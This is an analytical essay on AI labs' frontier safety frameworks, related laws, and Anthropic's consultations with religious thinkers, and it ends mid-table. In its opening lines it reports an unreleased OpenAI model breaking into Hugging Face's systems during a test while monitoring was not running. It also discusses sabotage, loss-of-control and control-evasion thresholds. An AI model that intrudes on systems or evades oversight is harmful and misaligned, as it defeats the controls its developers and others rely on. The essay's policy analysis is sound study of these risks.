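"Ethics washing" is a poor description of a policy that requires a fifth more computing power. But the safeguards depend on the company's estimate of what a model can do. During a test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constantin reports that the monitoring was not running on that model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from December 2023.

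Companies also have a lot of freedom to decide whether a model has met a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that OpenAI's thresholds are mostly described in words and not clearly linked to particular tests or scores. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but anyone can check this claim against OpenAI's framework.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more quantitative. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model would meet the threshold by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would also consider it met if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of automation. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double speed, one year would bring two years' progress, or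 an 81-fold gain.

In July 2026 Anthropic revised this threshold to depend on the overall pace of research. If AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much, the threshold would not be met. The company admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". In November it told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. Outsiders could partly check the claim about the model by testing it, but the claim about the company's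 research depends on plans and forecasts that only the company has.

Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do after a model crosses a threshold. In the first version of its policy, it committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

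### The three lists compared

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July, as current on December 2. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was under revision, but OpenAI applied that version to Astra. The table shows where each company has set a threshold in its voluntary policy.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
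|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes, for known and for novel weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | No, a research topic | Yes, with chemical and biological |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, for sabotage by a model | No, related research topics | Yes, merged with AI research in 2026 |
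| Manipulation | No | No, dropped in 2025 | Exploratory, added in 2025 |
| Discrimination | No | No | No |

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) describes company frameworks as converging on three dangers, which are cyberattack, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. This fits the industry as a whole, but these three companies agree less closely. All of them have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated research, but Anthropic has none for cyberattack, and only Google DeepMind has one for nuclear weapons.

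The labs' lists look more alike in the separate documents they have written to comply with new laws. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers essentially the same four. In it, OpenAI says it does less on nuclear weapons because builders need material that is hard to get and because much of the necessary knowledge is classified. The company therefore cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting.

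The companies control their own lists. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, welcomes the "tracked capability levels" added alongside the critical ones, but concludes that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

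Anthropic plans to have outside experts review its risk reports, and they may publish their criticism. It will ask them whether the information is adequate, whether the reasoning is sound, where they disagree and how to reduce the risks. It will not specifically ask whether a category of risk is missing, but a reviewer could still raise this, especially since each report must explain how the company chose which catastrophic risks to assess.

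### Research lists, rules for users and triggers

A company's framework can omit a harm that the company knows about and works on. Labs also keep research taxonomies, which sort possible harms for study, and usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model. A lab can close the account of a customer who breaks the usage policy, but only the framework's thresholds commit the lab to changing its own plans.

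In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. The paper described 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxic language; leaks of private information; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from talking to a humanlike machine; and effects on jobs and the environment. A revised version in 2022 separated risks that researchers had already observed from those they anticipated. It listed discrimination as observed and help with cyberattacks as anticipated.

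Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024. It set thresholds for cyberattack but none for discrimination, so a finding about discrimination did not trigger any safeguard. The company's own researchers had put discrimination at the top of their taxonomy of 21 risks. That taxonomy also had an omission, the risk that a model might escape its developer's control.

A usage policy covers only part of this gap. A recruiter who tells a chatbot to reject women when ranking job applicants breaks the lab's rules. But if the model ranks women lower without being told to, the recruiter may have broken no rule and may never learn of the bias. Labs do test their models for bias, so the lab might discover the problem and might well fix it, but its framework would not require it to.

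Anthropic says that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with concerns other than catastrophic risks. It prefers to keep the framework focused on the risks it considers most important.

Two companies include discrimination in their frameworks. According to Silva and Oduro, NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review it. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. NVIDIA mainly sells chips, and Cohere sells models to businesses, which can face lawsuits if their software discriminates. These business differences may help explain why the two companies included discrimination. Neither competes directly to build the most powerful general-purpose model, so each may also have had less to lose from a longer list of harms. Their frameworks show that discrimination can be included,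 even if the required response is a review rather than a halt.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. The company worried that someone could use a highly persuasive model to manipulate large numbers of people. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion and low risk for the other three. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had promised at the time not to release any model rated above medium risk.

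In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of harms. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the revision as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

Fortune reported that experts disagreed about OpenAI's new framework. Some praised its clearer categories and greater attention to new threats, such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. The blogger thezvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks.

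By February 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research tool had reached a medium rating in all four risk categories. The company dropped persuasion but kept tracking the other three in some form, so the ratings alone don't show that it made the change to avoid blocking a release.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Several of these criteria are difficult for persuasion to meet.

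The risk from persuasion is probably plausible and measurable. OpenAI had already rated GPT-4o for persuasion, and a company can measure a model's persuasiveness by having it argue with volunteers and comparing their opinions before and after. These experiments cost more than an automated test, but OpenAI could afford to run them before a release.

Severity is harder to establish. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A foreign government that used a chatbot to swing an election might cause neither, though many people would consider this a severe harm to democracy. However strongly a model swayed the volunteers, persuasion could therefore fail the severity test because OpenAI measures harm in casualties and dollars.

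Propaganda is also much older than AI, so persuasion may fail the novelty test, which resembles the European roboticists' word-replacement test. But an AI that argues with millions of people individually is arguably new. It is also unclear whether persuasion meets the last criterion, because people can change their minds again, but an election result usually stands for years.

OpenAI's main argument now, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, is that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than tests before it. This makes sense for influence campaigns, because a test can show that a model writes convincing messages, but not that someone is running a thousand fake accounts. The ability to write convincing messages can also help a health agency promote vaccination.

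Much of this also applies to cyberattacks. A test cannot show who will attack whom, and the ability to find security flaws also helps the people who fix them. OpenAI still tests its models for cyberattack capability before release, so that it can prepare stronger safeguards if a model scores high. A persuasion test could serve the same purpose.

OpenAI restored manipulation as a category in the 2026 document, a year after dropping persuasion, because European rules require companies always to assess this risk. The company sets three tiers of severity for each of the other dangers in the document but none for manipulation, which therefore has no threshold. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory".

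### Ten thousand separate injuries

A company's threshold and its definition of severe harm can both miss a harm that is unlikely to affect any one user. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot, and over a year it seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, perhaps by encouraging a delusion until the person needs hospital treatment. That is 10,000 people, but they live in different places and fall ill at different times, so there is no single large incident.

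Tests before release would probably miss the problem. If the company tested the model on 1,000 realistic simulated users, it would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing even one case. It would need about 300,000 for a 95 percent chance, and the simulations would have to reproduce how vulnerable people behave over weeks of conversation.

Real users would provide more evidence, but some of them would have these illnesses for other reasons. Suppose 10 in 100,000 would have needed hospital treatment anyway, and the chatbot raises the figure to 11. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a study would need two groups of about 16 million people each. Few outsiders could run a study that large. The company has enough users, but it would also need medical data and a fair comparison group.

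A capability threshold depends on whether a model can do something new. The chatbot in this example may have no unusual ability, and the model before it may have been just as risky. Injuries can also rise without any change to the model. If the number of users doubles and the injury rate stays the same, the number of people harmed doubles to 20,000, while every evaluation gives the same result.

This case would arguably meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because 10,000 grave injuries are "thousands". It would more likely fail the requirement that the harm be immediate or irreversible. A company can notice the problem and correct the model to protect future users, though some people already harmed might never recover.

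The numbers are invented, and the true rate for any chatbot could be much lower or higher. A fair assessment would also count the benefits. If the same chatbot persuaded two in 100,000 users to get help in time, it would prevent more serious harm than it caused, so withdrawing it would make things worse. Instead of requiring withdrawal, a threshold could require the company to investigate once the estimated number of serious injuries passed a certain level, much as drug companies must follow up reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale.

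### The case for a short list

The labs have good reasons to give catastrophic risks special treatment, most obviously the scale of the harm. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns attacks at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people. A one in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, the same as the number of people injured in the chatbot example. The pathogen also couldn't be recalled, whereas the company could correct the chatbot after the first few hundred injuries.

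Labs also know more about these risks than almost anyone else. Before a release, only the developer and the testers it admits can find out whether a model helps people make weapons, and governments can't safely wait for an attack before acting. By contrast, laws have covered discrimination and dangerous consumer products for decades. In the United States, a rejected job applicant can sue an employer for discrimination under the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

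The argument from existing law has limits, because the labs track models that could assist with murder and computer crime, which are also illegal. The difference is that a court can compensate a rejected applicant but cannot undo a pandemic. Even then, the law helps the applicant only if she suspects that the software treated her unfairly and can prove it. Enforcement also varies, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that disadvantage a group without proof of intent, the form that algorithmic bias usually takes.

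The argument that dangerous abilities are easier to test is weaker still. A tester can check a model for hiring bias by submitting thousands of applications that differ only in the name, which is cheaper and safer than finding out whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. Thresholds for hiring bias also exist. Under federal guidelines from 1978, US agencies generally treated it as evidence of discrimination if an employer selected one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group.

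A lab could reply that bias does not appear at a particular level of capability. Every model has some, so a rule that stopped all biased models would stop every release. That is a good reason to require something other than a halt, such as the review that NVIDIA prescribes. The strongest argument for leaving discrimination out is probably focus, because a team responsible for preventing pandemics may do that job worse if it also has to handle every other complaint about AI. But then another team in the company needs comparable authority over the other harms, and a usage policy does not give it that authority.

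### From company policy to law

According to GovAI, laws in California, New York and the European Union built on company frameworks. In each case, legislators or officials made the companies' promises more binding and changed the list of harms.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

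- given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The law kept the industry's main categories and set numerical thresholds for them. It also requires companies to report serious incidents and protects employees who reveal dangers. Anthropic uses a looser definition of catastrophic risk in its voluntary policy and addresses the legal definition in a separate document.

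California's definition would not count the injuries to the 10,000 people in the chatbot example, even though that is 200 times the number in the definition, because they did not happen in a single incident. Removing the single-incident requirement would not change this, because a chatbot that encourages a delusion has not helped with a weapon, committed an autonomous crime or evaded control.

California addressed some of these harms in other laws and rules. Another 2025 law, SB 243, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide, and state civil rights rules cover automated hiring. Leaving these subjects out of SB 53 was therefore partly a division of labor among laws, unlike the European roboticists' decision to drop privacy without assigning it to anyone else.

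New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered cases in which a model helped cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through CBRN weapons or certain crimes the model committed autonomously. The harm did not have to come from a single incident, but the list of causes would still have excluded the chatbot's victims. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. New York added a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and an office to oversee developers. Other rules, such as New York City's requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools, still covered hiring.

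The European Union went further in its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess the risks of CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). They must also follow a structured process to look for other risks, and run open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behavior.

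This second requirement could cover many of the harms missing from company frameworks. The code's objectives, in Zacherl's unofficial online edition, include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. An appendix gives examples of risks companies might consider, including those to public mental health, privacy and non-discrimination. A developer that took these examples seriously could treat the injuries to 10,000 users as a systemic risk. The AI Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment.

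But the developer still carries out the search. OpenAI says that its analysis "currently" covers four categories of systemic risk, the same four that the code makes compulsory, so its open-ended search has not added any. The compulsory list has had a clearer effect, because it required OpenAI to consider manipulation again after the company had dropped it.

Companies and legislators influence each other. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would require developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results, and answer to an agency that could act on them. The four risk categories include biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. The agency would have far more power than a company's safety team, but only over the listed risks. Chatbot users would still have to rely on other laws for protection from other harms.

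## Choosing who is consulted and what they are asked

Company safety policies, and the laws based on them, start from somebody's list of harms. An ethics consultation, in which a platform asks outside experts or citizens for their views, can give them a chance to change that list. Their chance of doing so depends on choices the organizer usually makes alone: whom to invite, what to tell and ask them, whether they may talk about it afterward, and what their answers can change.

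Suppose a company sells a chatbot that tutors schoolchildren and invites a dozen people to advise on it. If they are all teachers who use the chatbot, the company will hear little about why other schools gave it up. If it shows the advisers average test scores, they may not think to ask about the children who fell behind. If it asks how patient the tutor should be, a mother who wants her son to have a human teacher must change the subject to say so. A confidentiality agreement could keep her from finding out whether other parents feel the same. And if the company is willing to adjust only the chatbot's tone, she won't get a human teacher for her son even if she persuades all the other advisers.

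### Invited and uninvited participation

In *Public Participation in Science and Technology* (2007), the British sociologist Brian Wynne distinguished two ways the public takes part in decisions about technology. In invited participation, an institution organizes an event and asks people to come. In uninvited participation, people organize themselves, through protests, petitions, lawsuits or their own research. Wynne worried that organizers of invited participation tend to decide beforehand what the issue is. In the British debate over genetically modified crops, for example, officials mostly asked whether the crops were safe, while many citizens also wanted to know who needed them and who would control them.

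Robotics4EU, the European project that was designing a scale for society's readiness to accept robots, is a large example of invited participation. It used five categories of issues, received 1,232 survey responses and consulted 742 citizens. Numbers this large make a chance result less likely, but they don't make up for missing questions. If citizens can only rate concerns in five categories, and none covers whether the money should go to human carers, asking ten times as many people will not reveal what they think about it, though a blank space for comments might.

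Uninvited participants choose their own questions, but because they are self-selected, a petition shows little about the views of anyone who didn't sign it. A petition can still have a large effect. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her, citing her views on transgender people and immigrants, and another member withdrew. Google canceled the council just over a week after announcing it. The employees had successfully challenged Google's choice of advisers before anyone could challenge what those advisers would be asked.

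### Whom Anthropic invited

Anthropic's consultation lasted much longer and was mostly private. In autumn 2025 Christopher Olah, a co-founder who studies what happens inside AI models, began contacting religious thinkers, and months of meetings and calls followed. Elizabeth Dias described the talks in the New York Times on September 29, 2026, after interviewing Olah and 20 religious and philosophical thinkers involved. The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted her report as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026).

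Anthropic described its own consultations in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026). It wanted to discuss what a good future with powerful AI could look like, and what it means for a system that talks to millions of people to be good. It also wanted advice on Claude's constitution, which describes the values and behavior it wants from its Claude models. The company had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 "religious and cross-cultural groups", which it did not list.

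Participants have since made part of the list public. Greg Cootsona, who directs an organization that brings religious thinking to AI, writes in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens* that he attended a meeting on March 30 and 31 with fourteen other Christian scholars. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that a late April meeting included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. In RNS's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026), Jenna Nicholas, a venture capitalist and member of the Baha'i community, also mentions Buddhist teachers and investors. *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk who leads the Vedanta Society of New York, visited groups in San Francisco twice.

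The guests held a wide range of beliefs, but they had other things in common. Cootsona was invited by email, and Brian Patrick Green, who teaches technology ethics at Santa Clara University, was invited through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. Asking around is a sensible way to find thoughtful people, but it mostly finds people who know one another and already work on ethics, religion or technology. Ramesh says counseling and mental health professionals also took part, and they may have spoken for vulnerable users. None of these accounts describes Anthropic inviting a group of people because they had lost work to AI or been harmed by a chatbot.

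At the time of the March meeting, the Trump administration had barred government departments and contractors from using Anthropic's technology (Beliefnet, 2026), so the company might also have wanted allies among Christian leaders. But the dispute cannot explain why Olah's outreach began, because he had started it the previous autumn, before the ban.

Green told Scientific American that the meetings were sincere and not ethics washing. He thinks religious thinkers would quickly notice if the company was pretending, and the backlash would hurt it. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, thinks it may make more sense to judge what companies do, whatever their intentions, and to consider the incentives their business model creates. Her test is more useful here, because how Green's hosts behaved toward him doesn't show how they will act when his advice would cost them money. Green said that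 everyone at his own meeting listened with interest, but nobody was sure what to do with the information afterward.

### What participants saw and what they could repeat

Anthropic gave some participants a bound copy of the constitution. Several thought the company had designed it to look like scripture, according to an essay by the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships and funds AI projects meant to help people flourish. In *NYT*, a response to the Times report, the Catholic commentator Hale (2026) adds that guests also received a handwritten thank-you note and a coffee mug. In April, after a day of meetings, an Anthropic leader took a group to dinner at an expensive San Francisco restaurant. The theologian David Decosimo complained that the company had courted religious leaders under nondisclosure agreements while "wining & dining them to the max."

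The confidentiality agreements are a more serious concern than the dinners, which probably did not change many scholars' theology. Dias reports that many participants had to sign an agreement not to reveal Anthropic's unpublished research, and that the company wanted key aspects of many conversations kept confidential. The rules varied. Cootsona's group met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what people said but not who said it. Sarvapriyananda discussed his visits on a public panel at Oxford in August, but in October Ramesh reported that some participants still described details of their meetings as confidential.

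Companies have ordinary reasons to protect unpublished research, especially from competitors. Without the confidentiality agreements, Anthropic might have shown its guests only what it had already published, and they would have learned less. But a theologian who sees a surprising result about the inside of a neural network usually can't tell whether the researchers have interpreted it correctly. She would normally ask a computer scientist or neuroscientist with no connection to the company. If the agreement covers the result, she has to rely on the people who showed it to her.

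### Claude's character and its moral status

In its May statement, Anthropic said the first round was about "moral formation", a religious term for how people develop good character. The company asked what it means for an AI to be good, which traits it should show and when, and how its character could hold up under pressure. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, would be one sign of weak character. Anthropic was asking what Claude should be like, on the assumption that it will exist and talk to millions of people.

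Participants did not always agree on an answer. Cootsona's group discussed how Claude should respond to someone in despair who might harm themselves. The group heard that in an earlier discussion, a Catholic had suggested Claude remind the person that they are a child of God and can return through repentance. A Buddhist had said that the trouble was attachment, and that people have no soul. Someone suggested training Claude to integrate both perspectives, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that, since the two answers rest on opposite beliefs about what a person is. Claude could choose between them by asking about the user's religion, but treating someone in danger that way would be a decision that came from neither tradition.

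The conversations also concerned what people might owe to Claude. Anthropic's staff, who seemed pained by users' abuse of the model, showed Cootsona's group examples of despondent output in which Claude had written, "I am broken. I cannot fix this." At a March meeting attended by Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, the guests discussed whether a model threatened with shutdown was a tool about to be switched off or a creature facing death, and whether it could be a child of God. The Cosmos Institute reports that some attendees became visibly shaken.

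Dias concluded that the meetings had two purposes. One was to learn how Anthropic might apply old moral traditions to its models. The other was to raise the possibility that the models are conscious or have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Rabbi Mois Navon, a former computer engineer who wrote his dissertation on the ethics of conscious machines, sat next to Olah at the April dinner. Listening to Olah and his colleagues talk about Claude, Navon realized, "They're relating to it like a conscious being."

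Many of the people Dias interviewed arrived skeptical. Some remained uneasy, but many left ready to take the question seriously, and a few were convinced. Olah may have changed their minds with good evidence, and doing so is not an abuse of power. Guests were also free to disagree. Sarvapriyananda, for example, said publicly that he saw no clear answer to what selfhood is for today's AI or for humans. But if religious leaders later tell their communities that machine consciousness is a serious possibility, the public may take this as the independent judgment of several traditions, even though it came partly from one company's presentations.

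It is hard to tell where the company's interest in the subject lies. A possibly conscious chatbot sounds more impressive than ordinary software, which may help to sell it, but it could also bring duties that no software company has, such as limits on deleting old models. Anthropic had already made its interest public by acknowledging in the constitution that it does not know whether Claude has moral status. But its May statement on the meetings does not mention consciousness or moral status, so a reader would have learned of only one of the two purposes that Dias describes.

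Véliz had a related worry that religious language around AI makes honest conversation harder. She thinks it can make people tribal and resistant to argument, and that it gives leaders more power to inspire obedience. Describing Claude as possibly a child of God could have these effects even if everyone who does so is sincere.

### An idea that became an experiment

The consultations led to at least one experiment. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character, participants kept returning to the role other people play in moral development. Someone under pressure to act against their own values may turn to a mentor, who serves as a kind of external conscience. Anthropic wondered whether something similar would help a model.

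Anthropic gave Claude an optional tool that returned a brief reminder of Claude's ethical commitments when called. Claude called it right before actions with serious consequences, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When researchers built the tool into Claude's decision-making process, Claude misbehaved at "markedly lower rates" on several of the company's internal tests.

Anthropic gave no figures and acknowledged that it did not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. A third version of the tool could help separate the two effects. Suppose Claude misbehaves in 10 of 100 tests without the tool, in 6 when the tool returns a neutral sentence, and in 4 when it returns the ethical reminder. The pause would then account for four of the six cases avoided, and the content of the reminder for two. The reminder might also lead the model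 to treat the situation as a test, and the improvement could then disappear in ordinary use.

The experiment is good evidence that Anthropic used something it heard. The idea also suited the company unusually well, because it addressed a problem Anthropic already wanted to solve, its engineers could build it quickly, and existing tests could show whether it worked. Green told Scientific American that the company was "looking for what works". A guest who proposed slower model releases would have had no comparable test to run.

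Some believers object to this practical attitude in principle. Chapman (2026), in *Manufacturing Virtue*, recalls growing up in a strict Christian sect that taught its members to perform humility through long skirts and the right words. She argues that Anthropic risks a similar mistake by treating religion as a tool for alignment, the effort to get AI to do what people want. In her view, Christian virtue depends on a love that nobody can produce on demand or detect from behavior alone. This objection matters a great deal to a Christian deciding whether to help, but less to someone who only wants a chatbot that does not deceive its users, because behavior is most of what counts for that purpose.

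Others, including Wakanyi Hoffman, who works on African indigenous knowledge and AI, have objected to the timing of this kind of outreach. When the Christian scholars met in San Francisco, Claude had been on the market for three years, and Anthropic had published its current constitution two months earlier. The company can partly answer this objection, because it had asked people from different fields and traditions for comments while writing the constitution, and these exchanges grew into the later meetings. It also hopes the meetings will inform future versions of the constitution, the values it trains into Claude, and the range of behaviors it tests. Broader testing could matter most, since a new test can reveal a harm that nobody at the company was looking for. But once a product is on sale, it is easier for outside advice to improve it than to stop it.

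### What users should remain able to do

The Cosmos Institute argues that Anthropic asked the traditions how to form Claude's character but almost never asked how Claude forms the character of its users. Someone who brings a half-formed problem to a chatbot may adopt its framing before deciding what matters to them. Each time, the user gets a good answer but misses some practice in working one out. People are more tempted to defer to a model as it gets better, so their own judgment could get worse while the model's improves.

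The institute thinks this undermines Anthropic's commitment to pluralism. The company does not want Claude to favor one tradition over others, and its researchers have counted more than three thousand distinct values in Claude's responses. But a choice among ways of life is of little use to someone who can no longer weigh them. The religious groups might have helped, because their traditions all have long experience of forming people. For example, a rabbi could have explained how students learn to argue about a text for themselves and when a teacher should withhold the answer.

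The institute's writer put the question to two people at Anthropic. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the company had not measured whether Claude leaves its users better able to think without it. He suggested that Claude could encourage people to develop their own views, and sometimes send them back to their diaries, friends or families. Chloe Lubinski, who leads the work with the traditions, called the question vital but said the answer lay across society, in philosophy, the traditions and institutions outside the labs.

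Participants' own accounts weaken the objection somewhat. Nicholas recalls in RNS that her two days in April centered on what it means for a human being to flourish, and that one of the main questions was how to train the model to reduce loneliness rather than worsen it. Cootsona's group also discussed economic effects. The meetings did consider users, then, but the loneliness question is still about what Claude should do, and a company could answer it without deciding what people should be able to do for themselves. Because so much remains confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much time each subject received.

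Clark's admission is stronger evidence because it concerns what the company measures. A researcher could study the effect he described by randomly assigning volunteers to write and plan with or without Claude for three months, then comparing how many flaws each group finds in an unfamiliar argument without help. This would cost more than automated tests of a model, and the result might embarrass the company. It might also show that people learn from a good chatbot.

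Lubinski is right that a company should not decide alone what makes a good thinker. But schools and churches do not control when Claude answers and when it asks the user to try first. Anthropic makes that choice with or without a theory about it, and if the question is left to society, no one is assigned to work on it.

### The Vatican sets the terms

On May 25, 2026, Anthropic took part in an event it had not organized, where Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching. The Vatican included Anthropic because the company seemed to be putting ethics first. Cardinal Michael Czerny invited its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who declined, and Olah went in his place.

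In *Address by Christopher Olah*, Olah (2026) said that every frontier lab, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, naming money, competition, geopolitics, pride and ambition. He asked for the Church's help on three subjects: what the world owes the poor if AI replaces human labor on a large scale while a few rich countries keep the gains, how people and families can flourish alongside AI, and the nature of the models themselves. On the third, he said his team had found internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and that he did not know what this meant. He closed by asking for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend."

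Olah's public agenda was broader than the statement Anthropic had published six days earlier, because two of his three subjects were about people. In front of the pope, he raised the question of who gains from a technology, which the American nanotechnology programs had mostly left to activists. Doing so required little of Anthropic, though, since the speech contained no commitment to share the gains.

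Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) addresses the question of who decides. It includes a call to "disarm" AI, which Scientific American explains as freeing it from the assumption that technical power "automatically confers the right to govern." Leo also wrote that calling for machines to be aligned with human values is not enough without insisting on a further condition, which Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* presents under the heading of open ethical debate. On this view, a company could consult wise people, listen carefully, build an admirable chatbot, and still be at fault for settling its values in private.

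Leo also took a position on machine consciousness, writing in paragraph 99, which Hale quotes, that artificial intelligences "do not undergo experiences" and have no moral conscience. According to Hale's summary of the Times report, Olah saw an advance copy days before the event and proposed withdrawing over this point. Two participants told the Times that he and his colleagues afterward privately lobbied papal advisers to treat machine consciousness as a real possibility. The teaching did not change, and Olah still spoke at the event.

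Hale, who sides firmly with the pope, treats the lobbying as arrogance. It could equally be the kind of argument between people who disagree that Olah said it was reasonable to want. If Olah believed the Church was about to deny the suffering of beings that might suffer, he had a reason to speak up. The episode is more informative about procedure. In San Francisco, Anthropic chose the guests, the evidence and the questions. At the Vatican, Anthropic was a guest, and the Church published a view Anthropic disliked and thanked it for coming. The Church could do this because it did not depend on Anthropic for money, access or an audience.

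Few organizations are that independent, but smaller ones can also host. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Geneva-based interfaith organization arranged a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York in spring 2026, which representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI attended. The meeting was about how best to bring morality and ethics into AI. An outside host therefore chose the guests, though the topic was close to the one Anthropic had chosen for itself.

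### After the first round

Anthropic said in May that it would next talk to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions. Many of these conversations would go beyond moral formation to how AI is changing work, institutions and the distribution of power. It also promised to share more results from the experiment with the reminder tool.

The second part of the plan would answer much of the criticism, because questions about power concern Anthropic as well as Claude. By early December 2026 there was little public sign of it. Counselors and mental health professionals had taken part, which fits the plan to involve psychologists, but Anthropic does not appear to have published the fuller results of the experiment or an account of any discussions about work or power. Six months is a short time, and private meetings may have taken place, but while they stay private, outsiders cannot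 check whether a guest raised the company's own power or how the company answered.

### How OpenAI consulted the public

OpenAI has relied more on surveys and grants. In 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI should follow. Applicants could propose their own methods, but OpenAI suggested questions such as how far users should be able to personalize an assistant, or when an assistant should give medical or legal advice. It said the results would not bind the company, at least for now.

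In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to rank possible answers to sensitive requests and explain their choices. It compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, then changed some passages where the public disagreed and declined to change others. This consultation was easier to check than Anthropic's meetings because OpenAI published what it learned and how it responded. It was also narrower. Someone who ranks four answers to a question about abortion can show which one they prefer, but if they think a chatbot shouldn't discuss the subject with teenagers at all, they can at most say so in their explanation.

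In 2023, Anthropic tried a more open method with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans voted on principles for a chatbot and could write new ones for others to vote on. This let participants put questions on the agenda, though they still had to accept that there would be a chatbot with principles. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the result.

In a 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers. He did not name them. Without knowing who they were or what OpenAI asked them, outsiders cannot tell whether they discussed the company's conduct or only the wording of ChatGPT's answers, or whether any of them objected.

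Altman has said that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", as Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) reports. This sounds neutral, but the result depends on the weights. Suppose 100 people from three traditions vote on whether a chatbot should explain assisted dying to a terminally ill user. The numbers are invented:

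| Tradition | People | In favor | Share in favor |
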